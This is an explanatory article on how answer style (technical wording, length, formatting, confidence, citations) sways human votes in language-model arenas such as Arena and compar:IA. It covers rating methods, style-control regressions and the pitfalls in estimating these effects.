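# Style over substance in human votes on language model answers: the effect of technical wording, elaboration and confidence

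## What a pairwise vote records, and when a preference for style is a bias

People often compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking a question, reading answers from two models and voting for the one they prefer. Public websites collect many of these votes and turn them into leaderboards, and developers use the same kind of data to train new models. A person may prefer an answer for its content or its style. A vote is called "style over substance" when an answer wins because it sounds more expert or confident, or explains its method, although its content is no better than its rival's. These votes look the same as any others in the data, which makes it difficult to judge a leaderboard or analyse a set of votes.

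### How an arena works

A pairwise vote is a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt (the text the person typed), usually with the models' names hidden. An arena is a public site that collects pairwise votes and ranks models by them. The best-known one is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. According to Arena, researchers from the University of California, Berkeley created it. It became a company in 2025.

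According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the one that better fits their needs. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the reveal don't affect the ranking, and the site draws two models again after each vote, even if the visitor stays in the same chat. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena excludes those votes from the public leaderboard. A voter who finds neither answer better can call a tie. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a released set of such comparisons, codes a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1.

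The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) count more than 250,000 votes up to February 2026. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting, and they can react to single messages as well as vote on the whole conversation. The team treats reactions and votes as separate signals. The difference matters for questions of style because a vote on a whole conversation does not record which sentence decided it.

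Termignon and colleagues say that one reason to hide the models' names is to reduce the influence of brands and expectations. This removes the maker's reputation from the comparison, but voters can still see each answer's length, layout, vocabulary and tone. A voter who cannot judge the content has little else to go on.

In *$100M in eight months* (June 2026), Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported that the platform had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million visitors a month. These figures cover the whole platform, which also ranks models for images, video and web search. On 22 November, the text leaderboard listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). AI companies also test unreleased models on the site under codenames, and Arena shares some of the voters' feedback with them. The Next Web (2026) quoted Angelopoulos as saying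 that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as the firms that sell human labelling to model makers. If voters prefer a certain style, that preference may therefore influence the next generation of models as well as the ranking.

### From votes to ratings

To rank the models, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each language model one rating, so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Leaderboards express the ratings in rating points, on a scale where a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, then:

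P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. A gap of 7 points gives odds of 10^(7/400), or about 1.04 to 1, so Carbon has a 51% chance of beating Argon. Carbon has a 78% chance of beating Granite 4.1 8B, which is 222 points below Carbon.

The top models' scores are so close that a slight advantage can move a model up several places. Suppose a stylistic habit wins a model 52 votes out of 100 against an otherwise equal rival. By the same formula, that habit is worth about 14 points, which was the gap between fifth and fifteenth place on that November day.

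The ratings are calculated from all the votes at once. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the calculation as a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting an outcome with two possible values. Each vote becomes a row of numbers, with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right and a 0 for every other model. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The program then finds the coefficients, one for each model, that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Since the predictions depend only on differences between coefficients, adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. Arena multiplies the coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 only to bring them into the range of chess ratings. A 400-point difference means tenfold odds only if the coefficients are base-ten logarithms. LMArena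 has released its ranking program as open-source code, so analysts can run the same calculation on votes they have collected themselves.

LMSYS, the research group that first ran the site, counted a tie as half a win and half a loss when it introduced the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Under that rule, the 51% in the example is the share of votes won plus half the share tied. Because the ratings are uncertain, Arena also prints a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, which gives the best and worst ranks the model could have within the margins of error.

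Before December 2023 the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight. That suits players who improve, but most language models don't change. LMSYS also had the complete record of games, so it could fit all the ratings together and ignore the order of play.

While making the change, LMSYS split two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one model. The older version scored 1,201 points and the newer one 1,152, which corresponds to a 57% chance of the older version beating the newer one. LMSYS thought that users might really have preferred the older version, that the voters and their prompts might have changed over the summer, or that the comparison might have been unfair because the older version had left the site before newer models arrived. The ratings were consistent with all three explanations, so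 LMSYS put the older version back online and collected about 1,000 new votes, in which that version still did well.

The same limit applies to questions of style. Each rating is based on votes, and each vote consists of a prompt, two answers and an outcome. It does not include the voter's reasons or show whether the voter knew the subject or checked any claims.

### Substance, style and the features between them

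Substance is what an answer says: its correctness, its completeness and its fit to the question. Style is how an answer says it: wording, length, layout and tone. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A writes good code and factual answers but keeps them terse, while Model B is weaker on correctness and produces long, flowery, handsomely formatted text. An ordinary Bradley–Terry rating merges the two qualities into one number, so A and B could finish level for opposite reasons. (Style control, which adds style differences to the Bradley–Terry model, is an attempt to pull them apart.)

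Four features matter most when an answer sounds expert:

- Technical wording is the use of specialised terms. It becomes jargon where a plain word would have served the reader as well.
- Methodological detail means explicit steps, parameters, sources or procedures.
- Elaboration is added explanation, examples or qualifications beyond the bare answer.
- Confident wording is assertion without hedges or admitted uncertainty.

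Technical and confident wording are mainly matters of phrasing. Methodological detail and elaboration are harder to classify because they also add content, which may or may not be useful. A style effect is any difference in an answer's chance of winning that is associated with a style feature. It is a bias only if the feature did not make the answer better for the user.

### One question, four answers

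A cook asks, "My kitchen scale shows 3 grams when its pan is empty. How do I weigh out 200 grams of flour?" The table gives four answers and the amount of flour the cook would get by following each.

| Answer | Text | Flour in the pan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The scale reads 3 grams too high. Add flour until it shows 203. | 200 g |
| Jargon | The instrument exhibits a constant positive zero offset of 3 grams. Dispense flour until the indicated mass attains 203. | 200 g |
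| With steps | The scale reads 3 grams too high. With the pan empty, press the button marked "Tare" and wait for the display to show 0. Then add flour until it shows 200. If your scale has no such button, stop at 203. | 200 g |
| Wrong | This is a zero offset in the load cell. Subtract the offset from the target mass and dispense flour to an indicated 197 grams. This fully corrects the error. | 194 g |

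The plain answer and the jargon answer have the same content. "Zero offset" gives the cook no information beyond "reads too high", and "indicated mass" just means the number on the display. If voters in the cook's position favour the jargon answer, the style effect is a bias. A preference for the plain answer would also be a style effect, but not a bias, because the plain answer is easier to follow.

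The verdict changes for a technician who has to report a faulty scale and needs to distinguish a zero offset from a span error, in which the scale is out by a fixed percentage. A scale with a zero offset of 3 grams and a scale that reads 1.5% high both show 203 grams for a 200-gram weight, but for a kilogram they show 1,003 and 1,015. For the technician, "zero offset" is substance because it rules out a span error. The cook also has a use for the technical term "tare", since it is the word on the button, and an answer that avoided it to keep the wording plain would leave the cook searching for the right button.

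Whether explicit steps are useful also depends on what the reader needs. They help the cook, who asked how to do something, because resetting the scale also works for the sugar and butter that come after the flour. Someone who only wanted to know what number to stop at would have to read past the steps to find it. An instruction to let the scale acclimatise for half an hour and then average three readings looks rigorous but would not help anyone bake a loaf of bread.

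The wrong answer uses specialised vocabulary, sets out a procedure and expresses no doubt. Its only error is the word "subtract". Someone who counted technical terms and steps would rate it close to the good answers. Its confidence does not distinguish it either, because the plain answer is just as confident. That confidence is justified, and a warning that results may vary would only make the plain answer worse. A voter can find the error here with a little arithmetic, but many voters could not find a similar error in an answer about tax law or drug doses.

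Models sometimes write confident, detailed answers to questions that have no valid answer. In March 2026, Arena described a test of more than 80 models on questions with nonsensical premises. According to Arena, models that accepted the premise answered this way. The share of cases in which a model clearly objected ranged from 2% to 91%, depending on the model.

### Three explanations for a style that wins

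If the answer with more technical terms wins more often than its rival in a set of votes, one explanation is that the terms sway voters apart from the content. Voters would take technical vocabulary as a sign of expertise and vote without checking the answer. The jargon answer about the scale would then beat the plain one, and the wrong answer would get votes that it would lose if it were worded more plainly.

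The technical terms may also make the answers better, by naming the right button or ruling out the wrong fault, and voters may notice. If so, voters are rewarding substance, and an analyst who subtracted the advantage of technical wording would penalise good answers.

Or better models may happen to write that way. A model that has learned more may be right more often and also use more specialised terms. If voters care only about whether it is right, the terms would correlate with winning without contributing to it. Li and colleagues raise this possibility for length. In their example, working through a reasoning problem step by step (chain-of-thought) may both improve the answer and lengthen it, so the effect of the reasoning could be wrongly attributed to length.

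The explanations differ on what would happen if someone rewrote a plain answer in technical terms without changing its content. If technical terms sway voters, the rewritten answer would gain votes from readers in general. If the terms are useful, it would gain votes only from readers who had a use for them. If good models merely tend to use such terms, it would gain none. Recorded votes seldom include such a rewritten answer, so the fact that technical answers win is compatible with all three explanations. Li and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their own analysis, which they called observational, and said they hoped to run randomised trials.

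Different votes in the same dataset can also have different explanations. Technical terms may help voters in answers about programming and merely impress them in answers about diet. The influences can also have opposite effects. If strong models use many technical terms and voters find the terms slightly off-putting, technical wording will lose each answer some votes but still correlate with winning, because the strong models win for other reasons. A positive association in vote data and a negative effect when someone changes only the wording can therefore both be correct.

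### Liking as the measure, and liking as a sign

All of this assumes that a vote for the jargon answer is an error, and some people who work on arenas would disagree. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". There is a good case for this view, because people use these models for their own purposes, and a request for a wedding toast has no single correct answer. LMArena called human preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex", and gave this as a reason to let everyone have a say. Angelopoulos compares voting on models to voting in a democracy. If that is right, a clear layout or a reassuring tone is part of what the user came for, and a statistician who removes its effect is overruling the voters. Voters also mostly judge answers to their own questions, so they can usually tell better than any outside expert whether an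 answer fits what they wanted to know. On compar:IA, Termignon and colleagues found that visitors used the site's suggested prompts in fewer than 6% of queries.

The opposing view is that a vote is useful only as a sign that the answer is correct and does its job. Li and colleagues wrote in this spirit when they looked for ratings "more reflective of the model's intrinsic ability". Most people who consult a leaderboard did not cast the votes in it, and a company choosing a model to write its software gains nothing from strangers having enjoyed the tone. Another objection to counting enjoyment is that people vote before they have tried the answer. A cook who asks about dough votes after reading the answer but before making the dough, and the vote doesn't change if the dough turns out wrong. Developers who train on such votes teach their models to write answers that please people as they read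 them.

People who want votes to measure liking and people who want them to indicate quality disagree about fewer votes than one might expect. A cook who chose the wrong answer because it seemed right would withdraw the vote on finding 6 grams of flour missing. Even someone who wants to measure liking has no need to defend that vote, since it rested on a mistake of fact. The two camps disagree when the cook learns that the jargon answer and the plain answer say the same thing, and still likes the expert tone better. For the first camp, that preference is enough for the vote to count. For the second, the vote contains no information about which model is more capable. Defining bias by benefit to the user draws on both views, giving an answer credit for being easier to follow but not for being merely impressive.

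Different arenas have different users. Termignon and colleagues say their leaderboard reflects relative user preferences, and warn that it is affected by the prompts, the population of users and self-selection. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and science, technology and education account for about a third of its prompts. A student may need an explanation of a term that a working engineer already knows, so the same answer can contain jargon for users of one site but not for users of another.

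## Estimating style effects from recorded votes

An analyst who has the text of the answers as well as the votes can estimate which styles tend to win. The usual method, style control, adds the differences in style between the two answers to a regression that already includes which models wrote them, and each difference gets its own coefficient. Li and colleagues brought this method to arenas in August 2024 with LMSYS's *Does style matter?*. The most detailed application is *What Wins a Vote?* by Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), which covers vocabulary as well as layout and analyses 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models from compar:IA. Zilinskas works for compar:IA, and the other two work at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL.

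### From votes to coefficients

The July 2026 release of compar:IA's data is a table of 641,277 conversation turns, some with a vote. Zilinskas and colleagues kept only the last vote in each conversation in which the visitor picked a winner, and left out ties, as many analysts do. Tang (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Leaving out ties therefore disproportionately removes questions whose answers voters could most easily have checked, which may make a style effect look larger than it would across all comparisons. Counting each tie as half a win for each answer avoids this.

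The team next reconstructed what each voter had seen. In 11.2% of the conversations, the visitor kept chatting after the vote, so the stored conversation includes text that cannot have influenced the vote. The team therefore joined each model's messages only up to the vote, and counted tokens (words or pieces of words) in that portion. They also removed the hidden reasoning that some models produce before the visible answer.

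A program then counts the features of each answer. Formatting is easy to count because models mark it with symbols, such as double asterisks around a bold phrase or a hash sign before a header. The team counted bold phrases, headers, list items, code blocks and emoji. They added length in tokens, three readability formulas, two measures of vocabulary and two of sentence length, for a total of thirteen features.

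For each feature, the analyst takes the difference between answer A and answer B. LMSYS divides this difference by the sum of the two counts, because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33. Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference, which is 20 in both cases. This alone means that the sizes of the two teams' coefficients aren't comparable.

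The analyst then standardises each difference by subtracting the average over all votes and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences vary. Each coefficient then refers to a gap of one standard deviation, whether the feature is tokens or bold phrases. An 11% rise in the odds per standard deviation of bold is therefore not an 11% rise per bold phrase. The drawback is that the size of a standard deviation depends on the dataset, and it is smaller on a site where all the models format alike. In the thirteen-feature analysis, the team also capped the most extreme 1% of differences at each end to stop a few unusual answers from dominating the result.

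The regression estimates the model ratings and the style coefficients together:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … + γₖzₖ))

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, z₁ to zₖ are the standardised style differences, and γ₁ to γₖ are the style coefficients. Without the γ terms, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in natural logarithms. Each model has its own β, so a model that is always verbose and often wins gets a high β. The coefficient for length instead depends on whether models do better than usual when their answers are longer than usual relative to their rivals'.

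Raising e to the power of a coefficient γ gives the factor by which a gap of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of winning. A γ of 0.155 gives 1.168, which is a 16.8% increase in the odds. Multiplying γ by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it into rating points.

Extra columns can also account for effects other than style. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site had converted into comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these votes favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same organisation as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a column for each advantage to keep it from affecting the ratings. Zilinskas and colleagues did not need a column for position, because the left-hand answer won 49.9% of their votes.

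The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate a coefficient's margin of error. From the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, the program draws 127,092 at random, returning each one to the pool so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the regression, and repeats the process 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the 1,000 estimates forms the interval. LMArena has since replaced the bootstrap in its software with a much faster formula that gives the intervals directly. Zilinskas and colleagues also corrected for the number of features they tested, because one or two of the thirteen may look important by chance.

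### Measuring variety of vocabulary

No symbol marks a technical term. The closest measure in the compar:IA analysis is lexical diversity, the share of different words in a text. The plain version is the type-token ratio (TTR), the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Take this instruction:

*Press the button, wait for the zero, then add the flour.*

It has eleven words. "The" occurs three times, which leaves nine different words and a TTR of 9/11, or 0.82. Unfortunately, TTR falls as a text grows, because common words recur. Writing the same instruction twice gives 22 words but still only nine different ones, so TTR drops to 0.41.

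The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) largely avoids this. It takes the ratio inside a window of fixed length, moves the window along by one word at a time, and averages the results. With a window of five words, the instruction has seven windows:

| Window | Different words |
|---|---|
| press the button wait for | 5 of 5 |
| the button wait for the | 4 of 5 |
| button wait for the zero | 5 of 5 |
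| wait for the zero then | 5 of 5 |
| for the zero then add | 5 of 5 |
| the zero then add the | 4 of 5 |
| zero then add the flour | 5 of 5 |

The average is 33/35, or 0.94. For the doubled text, which has 18 windows, it is 84/90, or 0.93. MATTR hardly changes with length, but it also barely drops when a text repeats itself completely, provided the repetition falls outside the window.

Zilinskas and colleagues computed MATTR with a 50-word window, and it had almost no correlation with answer length (0.05). They excluded the 4.9% of answers that were shorter than the window, because MATTR can't be computed for them. The median answer was 691 tokens long.

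### Results from compar:IA

The table gives estimates from the joint model, which fits all thirteen features to the same votes at once. Each estimate is for a difference of one standard deviation in the feature, and the third column converts the change in odds into rating points.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| MATTR | +16.8% | +27 |
| Bold phrases | +11.0% | +18 |
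| Length | +8.3% | +14 |
| Headers | +6.8% | +11 |
| Coleman–Liau readability | +3.4% | +6 |
| Emoji | +3.3% | +6 |
| Code blocks | +2.4% | +4 |
| Mean sentence length | +2.3% | +4 |
| List items | +1.7% | +3 |
| Kandel–Moles readability | −0.8% | −1 |
| Share of long sentences | −3.6% | −6 |
| Flesch–Kincaid readability | −3.7% | −7 |
| TTR | −26.3% | −53 |

The intervals run from 14.9% to 18.9% for MATTR, from 8.8% to 13.6% for bold and from 5.7% to 10.6% for length. The estimates for list items, mean sentence length and two of the three readability formulas are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The third formula, Coleman–Liau, overlaps so much with the others that the team chose not to interpret it. Two of the three formulas were designed for English, so the French results are weak evidence that readability does not matter.

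A 16.8% rise in the odds changes the chance of winning by only a few percentage points. If two answers would otherwise have equal chances, the odds go from 1 to 1.168, and the chance of winning goes from 50% to about 54%. An answer that already had an 80% chance would rise to 82%. A model gains the 27 rating points only if its answers exceed its rivals' by a full standard deviation on average, which will be true of few models. All the style features together also do little to predict single votes. A regression with model identities and formatting matched 63.5% of the outcomes it was fitted to, and adding length and the language features raised this to 64.2%.

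The +8.3% for length is hard to interpret because the same regression includes TTR, which falls as answers get longer. TTR's large negative coefficient therefore contains part of the association between length and winning, and the +8.3% is only the remainder. Including TTR also affects the meaning of the +16.8% for MATTR, which compares answers with the same length and the same overall share of different words, one of which has more varied wording within passages.

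Length mattered more among short answers. Among answers below the median length, a gap of one standard deviation in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, against 6.3% among longer ones. MATTR showed the opposite pattern, with 4.5% higher odds for short answers and 16.5% for long ones. Short answers may often leave out something the visitor wanted. Once an answer is long enough to cover the question, more text may add less, and wording may count for more. If so, much of the length effect among short answers reflects substance.

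The team also compared votes cast after a single question with the 11.3% cast after two or more. In the joint model, the figure for bold fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, and headers from 8.6% to 3.5%. MATTR and length fell less, from 16.2% to 13.7% and from 10.9% to 7.7%. Perhaps bold type helps people navigate a single answer from an unfamiliar model, but influences them less once they have seen how the model handles a follow-up. However, visitors choose whether to continue, and those who do may have harder questions or read more closely anyway.

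Some formatting features were more consistently associated with winning than others. In the formatting-only analysis, the estimate for bold was positive in all fourteen subjects examined, from 15.0% in education to 63.7% in politics, though the interval included zero for three of the smaller subjects. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning when the visitor asked for code and 6.1% lower odds when the visitor asked for a piece of writing. This difference is hard to call a bias, because a code block preserves a program's layout and makes it easy to copy, but is of no use in a letter. The team sorted the requests by keyword and has not validated the sorting, so the exact figures are less reliable than the contrast between them.

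### Why MATTR is only an indirect sign of technical wording

The MATTR result does not show that voters reward expert vocabulary. An answer full of specialised terms may well contain many different words, but MATTR takes no account of which words they are. Replacing "press" with "actuate", "button" with "switch" and "flour" with "substrate" in the instruction above would leave every window's score unchanged.

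Technical writing can even score lower. In the earlier kitchen scale example, the plain answer has 13 words, all different, while the jargon answer has 19, of which 18 are different. Both are too short for a 50-word window, but the same can happen in longer texts. A careful engineer uses the term "load cell" every time, because a second name might suggest a second part. A writer who avoids repetition for elegance will use more different words without being more technical.

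Zilinskas and colleagues tested several other explanations for the MATTR result. Names of people and places add different words to a text, so the team repeated the analysis without capitalised words, and the estimate fell from 16.8% to 13.3%. Without common grammatical words, such as articles and prepositions, it was 11.7%. An alternative measure, MTLD, which is also less sensitive to length, gave 12.7%. The association therefore holds under a second measure, and names account for only part of it. But most technical terms in French are written in lower case, so removing capitalised words leaves nearly all of them in place. The team warns that MATTR may still reflect technical terms or specific subject matter, and avoids calling it richness of vocabulary.

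An answer could thus score high because it uses more technical terms, covers more aspects of the question, or varies its phrasing. An analyst who wants to study technical wording has to measure it directly, for example with a glossary for the subject or a measure of how rare each word is in ordinary text. A glossary would still count useful terms, such as "tare" for the button on the cook's scale, along with empty jargon.

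### Earlier estimates from Chatbot Arena and SEAL Showdown

In the 2024 LMSYS analysis, length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, which corresponds to 28% higher odds of winning, or 43 rating points, per standard deviation of the relative difference in length. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, each corresponding to an increase in odds of 3% or less. The votes date from a time when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked near the top, and there is no reason to assume that the same values hold for 2026 models.

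Newer votes also show how much the values vary. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a language model, and asked people at a conference and online to compare the models. The agents then retrained their models using the votes, and people compared the new versions. The researchers used LMSYS's formula to estimate coefficients for the same four style features from 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The table compares these coefficients with those from two analyses of Chatbot Arena.

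| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Chatbot Arena, 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold phrases | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Between the two rounds, about a week apart, the coefficient for length more than doubled and the one for bold fell to about zero. The models had also changed, but chance may explain much of the difference. The interval for length in the first round ran from −0.036 to 0.370, so those votes are compatible both with no effect and with an effect 1.5 times as large as Chatbot Arena's. Estimates for single style features will probably be about this imprecise in any study with a thousand votes.

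The 2025 column comes from *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025), which extended the analysis to tone. The paper used a language model to sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. In a regression that also included length, formatting and emoji, the coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone, −0.0258 for a neutral one and −0.0428 for a negative one. The coefficient for the number of emoji was close to zero (−0.0039). In unadjusted head-to-head comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the second result to requests such as "Roast me", where the visitor had asked for abuse.

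The instructions to the sorting model defined "neutral" as calm, factual and straightforward, which describes most technical prose. These votes therefore don't support the idea that people favour an answer for its dry, expert tone. They also don't show whether people favour confident wording, because both cheerful and flat answers can be written with or without hedges.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, collects votes from users who are already in conversation with one model when the application offers them a comparison with another. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%, with ties making up part of the rest. These raw win rates include any differences in quality between terse and verbose models. In a regression with style features, length,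 Markdown formatting and slower loading were all associated with winning. The report gives only the direction of these effects, with no table of coefficients to compare with those from Chatbot Arena.

The result for loading time is the opposite of what Termignon and colleagues had warned of on compar:IA, where visitors might take a fast answer for a more fluent or reliable one. Scale AI suggests that people associate a longer wait with more thorough work, but it acknowledges that something unmeasured may be responsible. One possibility is the extra reasoning that some models do before they answer. When Scale AI compared Claude models with and without such reasoning, the reasoning versions were slower but did better on difficult prompts. Users may therefore have preferred slower answers because they were better, rather than because they took longer.

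### Citations in Search Arena

Citations are the closest thing in vote data to methodological detail, since they show where a claim comes from. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes on models that search the web before answering. Answers with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.209.

A citation is useful only if the source supports the claim, so the researchers checked the citations in about 800 conversations. A program split each answer into claims, fetched the cited pages, and had a language model label each page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the regression. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. They found no significant effect for contradicting citations.

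If voters had opened the links and judged the sources, supporting citations would probably have helped an answer clearly more than irrelevant ones. The two figures are nearly equal, which suggests that many voters were responding to the presence of citations. This is the best evidence in recorded votes that people reward a sign of rigour without checking whether the rigour is real. It is not proof, because an answer that makes more claims will usually have more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the additional claims. "Irrelevant" also covers faults ranging from invented connections to inferences that go slightly beyond the source, so some of the claims with irrelevant citations may have been true and useful.

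The effect of citing a source depended on the kind of source. With the number of citations held constant, links to technical sites such as Stack Overflow had a positive coefficient (0.073) and links to Wikipedia a negative one (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues found that the Wikipedia articles cited in losing answers were often too broad for the question or, for news, out of date. Some voters may have cared whether a source suited their question. The coefficient for length was 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions, where elaboration adds less. Arena noticed in August 2025 that style effects in search differ from those in ordinary chat, and set its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley–Terry model while it studied them.

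### How the estimates go wrong

Long answers also tend to have headers, lists and bold type, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of each feature separately in a regression. Separating the effect of bold from that of length requires votes in which one answer is longer but the other has more bold. If such votes are scarce, the estimates depend heavily on a few of them. LMSYS reported a coefficient of 0.111 for lists when the regression included only formatting, and 0.031 when it also included length. In the French votes, headers were associated with 22.3% higher odds when they were the only style feature, 9.1% alongside the other formatting features, and 6.8% in the joint model, which used a slightly smaller set of votes. None of these three figures is the true effect of a header. It is safer to report each feature both alone and with the others, and to draw conclusions about a group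 such as "long and heavily formatted" when the separate estimates are unstable. MATTR and bold are the most stable of the French results. When Zilinskas and colleagues restricted the analysis to randomly chosen pairs of models, the estimate for MATTR went from 16.8% to 16.0% and bold from 11.0% to 12.4%, while length fell from 8.3% to 5.0%.

A second source of error is leaving out the columns for the models. If the better models happen to write long sentences, long sentences will appear to win votes. When the French team left out these columns, a longer mean sentence length was associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning; with the columns included, the figure was 2.3%. Including them also lowered the figure for MATTR, a measure of vocabulary variety, from 32.3% to 16.8%, and the figure for bold from 29.1% to 11.0%. Around half of the apparent reward for varied vocabulary, and nearly all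 of the apparent reward for long sentences, came from differences between models. The same caution applies to raw win rates. In the first round of RSI Arena, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, but Huang and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero in the regression, which used a somewhat different selection of votes.

Model columns account only for what is constant about a model, so they cannot remove all confounding. The same model may write in more varied language about subjects it knows well, and also be right more often about them.

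Repeated voters make the results look more certain than they are, because the bootstrap treats every vote as if it came from a different person. If one person who likes bold type casts 500 votes, they count as 500 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose that each person casts m votes and that any two votes by the same person have a correlation of r in whatever drives the coefficient. The variance of the estimate then grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. With 100 votes per person and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95, and the correct interval would be 2.4 times as wide. Resampling people instead of votes would fix this, but compar:IA's release contains no user identifiers. The French team resampled whole weeks instead, and the interval for MATTR widened only slightly, from 14.4% to 19.1%. Resampling weeks accounts for changes over time, but it doesn't show how many people cast the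 votes.

How much this matters depends on the site. On SEAL Showdown, about 60% of participants took part in three comparisons or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95.3% of the total. Some Chatbot Arena voters have been far more active, and Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated separate model rankings for 115 of them in *Personalized Benchmarking*. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. Such a filter is meant to catch people who vote arbitrarily, so it may well miss someone who reads carefully and always prefers a bulleted list.

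The most serious gap is that most vote data doesn't record whether the answers were correct. If answers in a certain style are more often right, and voters notice, a regression without correctness will attribute its effect to style. As a rough illustration, each vote could be scored 1 if only answer A is correct, −1 if only B is, and 0 otherwise. If being the only correct answer tripled the odds of winning (a coefficient of 1.10), and the correctness score rose by an average of 0.14 for each standard deviation of MATTR, a regression without correctness would give MATTR a coefficient of about 1.10 × 0.14, or 0.154. That would match the entire French estimate, even if voters did not care about vocabulary at all. Nobody has measured the real link between MATTR and correctness in these votes, but a link of that size would not be remarkable.

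Length can also be hard to separate from quality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared outputs that were built to differ in quality. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. No regression on those votes could separate a preference for quality from a preference for length. The researchers tried regenerating the outputs to reverse the difference in length, but acknowledged that writing to a word count may also change the quality.

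Some datasets include a judgement of the content. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers predicted the clinicians' choices from these scores in one regression and from surface features in another. The surface features explained the choices slightly better. This is limited evidence that even experts vote for style over substance, because the surface features included length and, where available, the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, and the completeness of a medical answer is a matter of substance. The same clinicians also made the choices and gave the scores, so a favourable impression of an answer could have influenced both.

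An analyst with access to the answers can take a similar approach on a smaller scale by choosing prompts whose answers can be checked, having someone who does not know the votes mark both answers for correctness, and adding the result to the regression. If the coefficient for technical terms or citations shrinks towards zero, voters were probably rewarding correctness. If it does not change, bias becomes more likely, although the answers may still differ in completeness and fit to the question. Rewritten pairs reduce these differences by keeping the content as constant as possible and changing only the style.

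## Finding rewarded traits that simple counts miss

A program can count bold phrases and distinct words, but no simple count shows whether an answer is precise, detailed or confident. Readers immediately recognise the confidence in the wrong answer about the kitchen scale, which says that a method "fully corrects the error". An answer could express the same confidence in many other ways, so a list of phrases would miss most of it.

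Researchers measure traits that simple counts miss in two ways. They can name a trait and have a language model label which answer in each pair shows it more, or they can search the answers for recurring differences without naming any in advance. The second method can find traits nobody thought to label, but someone still has to work out what each one is.

### Labelling a named trait

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open-source labelling tool that comes with a list of 40 traits. For each pair of answers and each trait, a language model picks the answer that shows the trait more, or reports that both or neither show it. The tool then compares these labels with the votes to check, for example, whether people usually vote for the answer labelled as more confident.

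The tool's main measure, strength, combines two quantities. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the labelling model picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the labels and the votes agree beyond chance. Because the labelling model sees the two answers in random order, chance agreement is 50%:

strength = κ × relevance, where κ = (agreement − 0.5) / 0.5

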